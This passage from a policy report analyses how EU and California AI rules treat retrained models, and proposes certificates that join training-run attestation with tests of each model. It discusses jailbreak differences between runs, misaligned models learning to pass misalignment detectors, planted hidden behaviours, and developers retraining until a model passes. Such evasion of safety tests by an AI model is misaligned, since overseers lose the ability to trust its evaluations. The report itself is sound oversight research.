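CERRE describes a company that periodically retrains its hiring software on the latest twelve months of applications. The new data is similar in kind to the old, but the new model may treat some demographic groups slightly differently. CERRE uses the case to show how hard it is to distinguish routine maintenance from a substantial modification. Rerunning the training with a new seed would look even more routine, because the data would not change.

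The definition is also hard to apply, because a provider must reassess the system if retraining affects compliance but may not know whether it does until it has tested the new model. Providers that assess themselves decide alone whether to reassess. A notified body offers some protection, because the provider must tell it about any change that "could affect" compliance, and the body decides whether to require a new assessment or add a supplement to the certificate.

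The EU's general guide to product rules, which CERRE also discusses, lets manufacturers skip tests of anything a modification did not affect. This is harder to apply to a retrained model than to a machine with a new motor, because retraining may have changed any of the model's behaviors.

When a system continues to learn after release, changes to it and its performance do not count as substantial modifications if the provider described them in the original assessment. A provider could similarly plan for run-to-run variation by setting limits on error rates and testing every retrained model against them. A plan that only listed retraining as an expected step would allow untested models to be released.

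Even a good plan can miss effects on other products. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to score patients' risk before surgery and a second to watch for complications afterward. The second sets its alarm thresholds using the first one's scores. A planned update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients but also changes what its scores mean, so the second system may work less well even though nobody has changed it.

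In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE recommends that the guidelines include examples of changes that do and don't qualify.

### Postponed dates and identical units

The high-risk requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

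The same regulation clarifies a grace period for systems already on the market. A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit before the deadline may keep selling other units "of the same type and model" without new certification, as long as the design does not change significantly.

This resembles the distinction in aviation between an approved design and the aircraft built to it. An exact copy of a model clearly counts as another unit of the same design, but it is less clear whether a model from a new training run does. If the design is the recipe, a provider could train a new model after the deadline and sell it without an assessment. If the design includes the weights, the new model differs from the old one, and the question becomes whether the difference is significant.

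The regulation does not settle this. Chang and colleagues' jailbreak results are a good reason to include the weights, at least for language models.

### What counts as one general-purpose model

For general-purpose models, the European Commission has come much closer to defining what counts as a single model. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's life begins when its "large pre-training run" starts. It remains the same model whatever the provider later does to it, before or after release. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

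This implies that a second full pretraining run produces a new model even if the recipe is identical, but that repeating only the post-training from the same checkpoint does not. The two midtraining runs that the Olmo 3 team averaged would also belong to one model under this definition, because they shared a pretraining run.

The boundary fits the jailbreak evidence better than it fits reinforcement learning. Under the guidelines, the very different models that Soubki and colleagues produced from one starting point would count as a single model.

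A model can need further checks even if it remains the same model. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced models, must assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life. The act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

A different test applies to another company that modifies the model, which becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Commission* (2025), notes that this threshold never applies to the original provider and that the new provider's duties cover only the modification.

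A third of the original compute is a very high threshold, equal to roughly 2 trillion tokens of further training for Olmo 3. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a legal blog post, reports that fine-tuning far below this threshold has quickly and materially changed models' capabilities. Fraser and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment showed that safety can change just as easily.

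### A partial register of runs

The act also has a notification rule that could serve as a limited register of training runs. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10²⁵ operations. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate the number of operations before the large pretraining run begins, so the Commission may learn of a run before it finishes. If each pretraining run starts a new model, a second run should need its own notification.

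The reporting requirement has two gaps. First, the act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market, so a provider might argue that it need not report a run it never intends to release. Second, repeating post-training, where covert selection is most practical, creates no new model to report.

### Reassessment under the Code of Practice

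Providers of models with systemic risk can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show they comply with the act. Independent experts wrote its safety chapter, which is available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

The chapter asks for a description of the training method and data, but it relies mainly on tests of the model. A developer must complete a full risk assessment before release and report it to the EU's AI Office. Several events can require an update:

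- The developer materially changes the model's capabilities or tendencies, for example through more post-training. If it plans to release the changed version, it must finish a new assessment first.
- Someone connects the model to new tools or uses it in a materially different way.
- A serious incident occurs, or better tests cast doubt on the earlier results.
- Six months pass, if the model is among the developer's most capable. There are exceptions, including for models that have not changed.

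A company may also have to review its whole safety framework if it materially changes how it develops its models and the change could make a model's risks unacceptable. This review is the closest thing in the chapter to reassessing a recipe.

A rerun of post-training falls under the first of these triggers only if the new version behaves materially differently. As with high-risk systems, the developer may need to test the new version to find out. The chapter says that when a model has many versions, the risk assessment should cover the most advanced ones, those with few safeguards and those in wide use. The report's list of versions need not include one that the developer trained and rejected.

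The chapter's testing standards address measurement noise. They suggest running an evaluation several times under different conditions and call for results that others can reproduce, but neither involves training the model again. Developers must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty, but the examples given don't include variation between training runs.

This omission matters little when a developer thoroughly tests the model it is about to release, because the results apply to that model even if its training run was unusual. It matters more when the developer relies on results from a different model.

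### Models similar to one already assessed

The chapter allows this for a "similarly safe or safer model". The developer compares the new model with a reference model, normally one that has passed a full assessment. The new model qualifies for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

1. The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way for the model to cause that risk.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin, on quick benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities.
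3. There are no known differences, and no other reasonable grounds, that suggest a materially greater risk.

A model that qualifies doesn't need independent outside evaluation for that risk. If it qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains a family of models such as Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the company shows that Opus is safe and uses similar safeguards on Sonnet and Haiku, it has few specific tasks left for those two models.

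A second run of an approved recipe could qualify easily, because its benchmark scores would probably be close to the first run's and a developer who had not looked for new weaknesses would not know of any. But a quick capability benchmark doesn't test for new jailbreaks, so it could miss weaknesses specific to the second run.

The allowance is more reasonable when a risk depends mainly on what a model can do. If the reference model can't help design a weapon and the new one is no more capable, the new model's vulnerability to different jailbreaks may add little danger. The allowance is less reasonable when both models have the dangerous ability and only their refusals or tendencies limit its use.

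Under a stricter reading of the third condition, the AI Office could treat the evidence of variation between pretraining runs as "reasonable grounds" for concern and expect a new search for jailbreaks before a developer uses the allowance. The chapter also requires a wider margin where measurement error makes the comparison uncertain.

If the reference model later loses its status, for instance because someone finds a serious flaw, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the assessments it skipped, which is a long time if the second model has the same flaw.

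### Developers' practice and California's law

Many developers also publish their own rules for deciding whether a model is safe to release. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists such frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

The tests of GPT-6 Astra show how limited outside checks of a release candidate can be. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version, while the Code of Practice describes at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. The comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol were between different models, so they can't show how much a second run of Astra's recipe would have differed from the first.

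California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as signed in September 2025, also works model by model. Developers must publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. A large developer therefore has considerable freedom to decide whether a rerun of its post-training needs a new report.

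### How the EU rules treat a second run

The table applies the EU rules to four things a developer might do with an approved model or its recipe. Several entries are inferences, because the rules don't mention reruns.

| Action | High-risk system | General-purpose model | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the weights exactly | No new assessment | Same model | No new assessment if its use stays the same |
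| Repeat post-training from the same checkpoint | Unclear | Same model | New assessment if behavior changes materially |
| Repeat pretraining with a new seed | Unclear | New model | New assessment, possibly reduced by the similarity allowance |
| Add another stage of fine-tuning | New assessment if the change is substantial | Same model | New assessment if behavior changes materially |

The rules best address variation between pretraining runs of general-purpose models, because each run starts a new model with its own assessment. The similarity allowance can undo much of this by accepting capability scores that reveal little about a run's particular weaknesses. For reruns of post-training, the Code relies on the developer to notice a material change. The high-risk rules don't specify how to treat either kind of rerun, but the Commission could address both in its guidelines on substantial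 modification by requiring providers to repeat the original tests on every retrained model.

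## A certificate that joins recipe attestation with tests of each model

An agreement between states could go further than current law by requiring a certificate that combines evidence of how the developer made a model with tests of that particular model. Nobody seems to have published such a scheme in full, but most of its parts appear in proposals for verifying AI agreements or in ordinary product certification.

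### Six steps

1. Qualify the recipe. The developer runs it several times under a plan that fixes the number of runs, the tests and the failing scores in advance. The results put an upper bound on the share of runs that turn out bad.
2. Fix the seed rule and open a run register. The developer commits to the recipe and data, a public source then supplies the seed, and the developer registers every run it starts.
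3. Attest the actual run. A verifier replays parts of it to check that the declared recipe produced these weights.
4. Test the finished model. Once all training is complete, the inspector runs the agreed tests and some that the developer has never seen.
5. Bind the certificate to the weights. The certificate contains a hash of the tested weights and lists the software, instructions and safeguards in place during the tests.
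6. Reopen the certificate after further training, a serious incident or a failed run of the same recipe.

Steps 3 and 4 match two goals in the framework of Baker and colleagues, who also call for checks for undeclared large-scale computing. The run register would depend on those checks. Step 5 follows Scher and Thiergart, who propose comparing hashes of a model's weights at training, evaluation and deployment. The seed rule comes from Choi and colleagues and later work on public randomness.

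The published proposal closest to the whole scheme is an appendix by Scher and Thiergart on safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A developer would submit its plans for training and testing, and an international body would approve or reject them. Verifiers would then replay parts of the training, authenticate the tests and protect the log of experiments against tampering. Scher and Thiergart don't ask for replicates, and they note that someone still has to make sure the safety cases are good.

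*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) also leaves that question open. It addresses whether a developer has declared its computing truthfully, and explicitly sets aside whether the declared work complies with any rule. Step 1 and the rule that failed runs count against a recipe are therefore a synthesis, adapted mainly from drug regulation.

Product certification offers a way to describe the result. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC distinguish several types of scheme in a draft standard, *Conformity assessment* (2012). In one, the certifier tests samples and issues a certificate for the product type. Items made later are not certified, and the manufacturer can only say they were made in accordance with the certified type. In another, the certifier tests part of a batch and certifies all of it. The published standard, ISO/IEC (2013), explicitly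 provides for both.

A qualified recipe would resemble a certified type. The developer could truthfully say that a new model came from a qualified recipe, but the model would not yet have a certificate. A tested model and its exact copies would resemble a certified batch, with the advantage that every item is identical. ISO/IEC's draft revision of *Conformity assessment* (2025) has an annex on schemes that assess several kinds of object. Such a scheme would suit a certificate covering both a recipe and a model. Publication is due in March 2027.

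### What a pass is worth

Suppose 5 percent of a recipe's runs produce a bad model, and the test catches 80 percent of bad models and wrongly fails 2 percent of good ones. Out of 10,000 runs, 500 would produce bad models, and 100 of those would pass. Of the 9,500 good models, 9,310 would pass. A model that passes is therefore bad with probability 100/9,410, or about 1.1 percent.

With b for the share of bad runs, d for the detection rate and f for the rate of false failures, the general formula is

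P(bad | pass) = b(1 − d) / [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

It is easier to see what each kind of evidence contributes by writing the same result as odds, the ratio of bad to good:

odds after a pass = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − d) / (1 − f)]

Process evidence determines the first factor, and test evidence determines the second. In this example, the test divides the odds by about five, however good the recipe is.

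| Share of runs that are bad | After passing a test that catches 80% | After passing a test that catches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 1.1% | 4.6% |
| 26% | 6.7% | 24.4% |
| 50% | 16.9% | 47.9% |

The 26 percent row uses the highest failure rate consistent with observing no failures in ten replicates. The true rate could be far lower, so 6.7 percent is a conservative figure rather than a best estimate.

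That figure also assumes that the study classified its ten replicates correctly. If the study used the same test, which misses a fifth of bad models, the test's errors weaken the evidence about the recipe as well as the evidence about each model. The bound rises to just over 30 percent, and the figure for a passing model rises to between 8 and 9 percent. If the test catches only 10 percent of bad models, ten clean replicates don't rule out any failure rate, even 100 percent.

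### Flaws that escape the test in every run

The calculation assumes each bad model has its own chance of getting caught. That assumption is false if the recipe gives every model the same flaw and the test never triggers it. The replicates and the finished model would then all pass, even though the finished model would certainly be bad.

Suppose the inspector thinks there is a 3 percent chance that a recipe is like this, and that otherwise 5 percent of its runs are bad, as before. If models with the undetectable flaw pass as often as good ones, a model that passes has a 4.2 percent chance of being bad, instead of 1.1 percent. Improving the same test would reduce only the part of this risk that comes from ordinary bad runs.

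Ten clean replicates should slightly raise the inspector's estimate that the recipe has the undetectable flaw, from 3 to 4.4 percent, because a recipe with that flaw would produce ten passes in a row 82 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the ordinary recipe. To lower that estimate, the inspector would need a different kind of evidence, such as tests under new conditions or a search of the attested training data for something that could cause the flaw.

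### Retraining until a model passes

A developer whose model fails the test can train another. If every run of its recipe produces a bad model and the test misses 20 percent of bad models, ten attempts have an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting at least one bad model past the test.

Even so, discarding failed models is probably safer than training a model to pass the test. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, gives an example in which a developer has ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one with the goals its developers intended, but only 10 percent of the ideas work. In the example, 90 percent of aligned models pass the test and 90 percent of misaligned ones fail. Penalizing failure during training may teach misaligned models to pass, so a model that passes might still have only a 10 percent chance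 of being aligned. If the developer instead discards each model that fails and tries another idea at random, the first model to pass has a 50 percent chance of being aligned.

The argument is correct for independent attempts with a known success rate, where the number of earlier failures doesn't affect the chance that a passing model is bad. But a commenter on the post objects that attempts are likely to be correlated, because alignment may be easy and many ideas work, or it may be hard and almost none do. An inspector has a similar problem, since the share of bad runs is uncertain.

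Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that 5 percent of the models the recipe produces are bad, and a 10 percent chance that all of them are. With the test from the main example, the number of failures before the first pass makes a large difference.

| Failed runs before the first pass | Chance that the passing model is bad |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 3 | 98% |

If the developer could make unlimited attempts and the inspector saw only the one that passed, the figure would be 11 percent. The inspector would learn nothing about the recipe from the pass, because either kind of recipe would eventually produce a pass.

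Failed runs should therefore count against the recipe and go into the qualification record alongside the replicates. One failure after ten clean runs, for example, would raise the upper bound on the share of bad runs from 26 to about 36 percent. The register should also count runs that the developer abandoned after seeing safety results, and list ordinary crashes separately.

For similar reasons, the FDA bans retesting a drug repeatedly until it passes. Outsourcing-Pharma's *New FDA guidance for out-of-specification test results* (2006) calls this "testing into compliance".

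The FDA's current guidance, *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), requires an investigation even if the manufacturer rejects the batch. The manufacturer first looks for a laboratory error. If it finds no clear evidence of one, it reviews production and checks whether the problem has happened before. If the process design is at fault, the manufacturer has to change the design.

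An AI developer could follow the same sequence, first checking the test and then looking for a cause in the training run. If it found one and changed the recipe, the new version would need its own qualification. If it found nothing, the failure would stay on the record. The rule gives developers a reason to hide failures, so it depends on an accurate run register.

The inspector's tests also have to stay out of training. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, argues that some signs of alignment are more useful in training and others are more useful held back for testing, because the signs left out of training determine how well a developer can measure alignment afterward. An agreement could let developers train on published safety tests while inspectors hold back a separate set.

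### Binding the certificate to the weights

A hash shows which model an inspector tested, but not whether that model is safe. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) makes this point about putting AI records on blockchains. It also argues that randomness makes it infeasible, even in principle, to check weights against a training pipeline. Gensyn's exactly reproducible pretraining run is a counterexample, at least for a model with 1.61 billion weights.

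The hash links separate records. The attested run must end in weights with that hash, the test report must cite it, and every deployed copy must match it. *AIBoMGen* (2026) demonstrates part of this with a platform that runs a training job and issues a signed list of materials, including hashes of the data, the model and its test metrics. Anyone can later check a file against the list. The signature is only as trustworthy as the platform, which matters if the developer's own government operates it.

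Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, link the tests to deployment. They use a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that outside software can't read and that can sign a statement of what it ran. The process has three main steps:

1. The developer sends the encrypted model to the enclave, and the auditor sends the encrypted test.
2. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed record containing the result and the hashes of the model and test.
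3. When the developer deploys the model, another enclave checks its hash against the record and refuses to run a different one. Each user receives a signed statement linking the answer to the tested model.

The prototype ran a compressed version of a Llama model with 8 billion weights. It produced 1.84 tokens per second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens per second and $0.12 on an ordinary GPU. An inspector would pay only about $870 for 30,000 responses of 500 tokens each, but one such enclave would need 94 days to produce them. Schnabl and colleagues expect that enclaves on GPUs could reduce the overhead to a factor of about five.

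The protocol also lets a developer test the compressed model and deploy the full one, with a signed record that one came from the other. That record is not enough for a safety certificate, and an inspector should test the version that people will use. The two versions scored 51.4 and 58.9 percent on a general knowledge test, although other differences in the setup may explain part of the gap.

Checking every answer after release is not yet practical. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that researchers have designed certificates that tie each output to particular weights, but that no vendor offers them. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a less demanding check, which relies on the fact that models with sufficiently different outputs must also have different internal activations. This check can detect a substitute whose behavior differs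 substantially from the intended model's, but it might miss a copy with one small, harmful change.

Further training changes the hash, so the old certificate no longer applies. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to attest the new training stage for a proprietary model. A verifier recomputes selected blocks of the fine-tuning inside secure hardware and compares the results with recorded hashes and values, within a numerical tolerance. Scher and Thiergart suggest that secure audit trails could also limit how far a model changes between outside testing and release. But Bakman and colleagues showed that a single update can undo a model's safety, so the inspector should repeat the safety tests however small the recorded change.

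A serious flaw found in one deployed model can affect other models' certificates. The inspector should check other models from the same checkpoint first, then other runs of the recipe. The flawed model's certificate could be suspended at once, while the others stay in force until new tests show whether those models share the flaw.

### Testing a foreign model without obtaining its weights

A foreign inspector needs to confirm that the test ran on the right model, and the developer needs assurance that the inspector can't steal the model. Several methods can meet both needs.

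| Method | What the inspector has to trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Secure chips in the developer's data center | The chip's design, manufacture and security | A state with physical access may be able to break them |
| A data center that both sides guard | Physical security that both sides can check | Someone has to build it and bring the right model there |
| Tests by the developer's own government | That government | It may share the developer's interests |
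| A zero-knowledge proof of the test result | The mathematics and software | Too slow for large models |

Secure chips are convenient because the model can stay in the developer's data center. Both sides approve the test program, and only a small result, such as pass or fail, leaves the chip. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety tests of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology group.

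The argument against relying on secure chips is that they have a poor security record. The same researchers cite 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel and AMD security features, and a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security module. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still describes a substantial but narrowing gap between commercial attestation and attestation that could resist a state with physical access to the chips.

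A small, jointly guarded data center avoids the need to trust every chip the developer owns and allows more thorough tests. Scher and Thiergart note that good evaluations may require fine-tuning a model or examining its internals, which is hard to reduce to a fixed program that both sides approve in advance. They suggest the two sides could build an AI system together to run such tests, but this assumes both could trust it.

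States could also accept each other's test results. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) explain in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that a national AI safety institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from its own jurisdiction, so institutes would probably need to recognize one another's findings. Aviation regulators use a similar arrangement for imported aircraft. Mutual recognition works between allies, but a rival state would have little reason to accept a favorable result on trust.

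Zero-knowledge proofs would require the least trust. In the protocol of Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, the other side chooses a test, and the developer runs it on the hidden weights and proves the result. The proof also shows that the weights came from the attested training run, so it joins steps 3, 4 and 5. The method is still limited to small models, though, and reveals the model's architecture.

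The jointly guarded data center currently looks like the best place for rivals to run the tests that decide whether a model gets a certificate. Secure chips could handle routine checks afterward, where a single successful attack would do less damage.

### Whether attestation should be a condition

One reason to require attestation is that replicates are evidence about a model only if it came from the same recipe. Without attestation, the inspector can't use the 5 percent or 26 percent figure. If the inspector instead started from an even chance that the model is bad, a test would have to catch about 99 percent of bad models for a pass to lower that probability to 1.1 percent. Another reason is that attestation makes it harder to plant a flaw that tests would miss.

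But a strict requirement would exclude many models for reasons unrelated to safety. Nobody has yet shown how to attest reinforcement learning, and exact replay can make training much slower. A developer might also have a safe model that predates the agreement and has incomplete records.

A reasonable compromise is to require attestation whenever a developer wants credit for its replicates. A developer that can't attest a stage could still apply, but the inspector would treat the model as a new design and test it more thoroughly. Any realistic amount of extra testing may still be too little for serious hidden flaws that tests rarely catch, and in that case the inspector should refuse to certify the model.

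Even full attestation protects mainly against accidents and cheating on the declared run. Baker and colleagues point out that a verification system is roughly as strong as its weakest part, because a cheating state will attack that part. Such a state might train a second model in a secret data center and never apply for a certificate. Replaying the declared run and testing the declared model would not reveal the second one.

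### When a changed recipe needs new replicates

The strictest rule would void a recipe's qualification after any change. It is easy to apply, and the caution makes sense because even arithmetic training weakened refusals in Lu and colleagues' experiment. But few developers would keep a recipe unchanged long enough to qualify it.

A looser rule would void the qualification only if the developer expects the change to affect safety. That would leave the decision to the developer, who has the most to gain from keeping the qualification and often can't predict such effects.

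The agreement could instead list permitted changes in advance and require new replicates for everything else. Permitted changes might include replacing a failed chip with an identical one or fixing a logging error. A new data mix, grader or training algorithm would require new replicates of the stage where it is used and every later stage. The attestation of the pretrained checkpoint would therefore remain valid after a change to preference training.

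Inspectors could also compare each new model with the earlier replicates. Suppose that ten replicates complied with an average of 6 percent of harmful requests, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If scores follow a bell curve, there is a 95 percent chance that the next run will score between about 1.3 and 10.7 percent. A score of 11 percent would pass a limit of 12 percent, but it would give inspectors reason to suspect a significant change in the recipe. This check would miss small shifts and any change in behavior that the test doesn't measure, so it can't replace the list.

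### Two objections to the combined scheme

For properties that are easy to measure, recipe attestation adds little once an inspector has tested the model, because direct tests can replace expensive replicate training runs.

The objection fails when bad models can pass. With the 80 percent test, a passing model is about six times as likely to be bad if its recipe produces 26 percent bad runs rather than 5 percent. The inspector can't see that difference in the model's own test results. Without a register, the inspector also can't tell whether a passing model was the first attempt or a lucky tenth.

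The opposite objection is that no test is good enough for the testing half of the certificate to matter. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK AI Security Institute's 2024 statement that evaluations can't currently act as a "certification" that a system is safe. The AuditBench results partly support this objection, since even the best tool found only 58 percent of planted behaviors.

Several tests together might do better than one. Three independent tests that each catch 58 percent of bad models would together catch about 93 percent. But if a fifth of bad models have flaws that none of the three can detect, they would together catch only about 78 percent, and adding more tests of the same kinds could not raise that above 80 percent.

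This objection is most serious for hidden dispositions and much weaker for jailbreaks and other failures that inspectors can provoke and count. A certificate should therefore list the failures it covers, with an estimated detection rate for each, measured on planted flaws where possible. If nobody has a credible estimate for a failure, the certificate should not cover it, and the agreement would have to limit what the model may do without outside checks.
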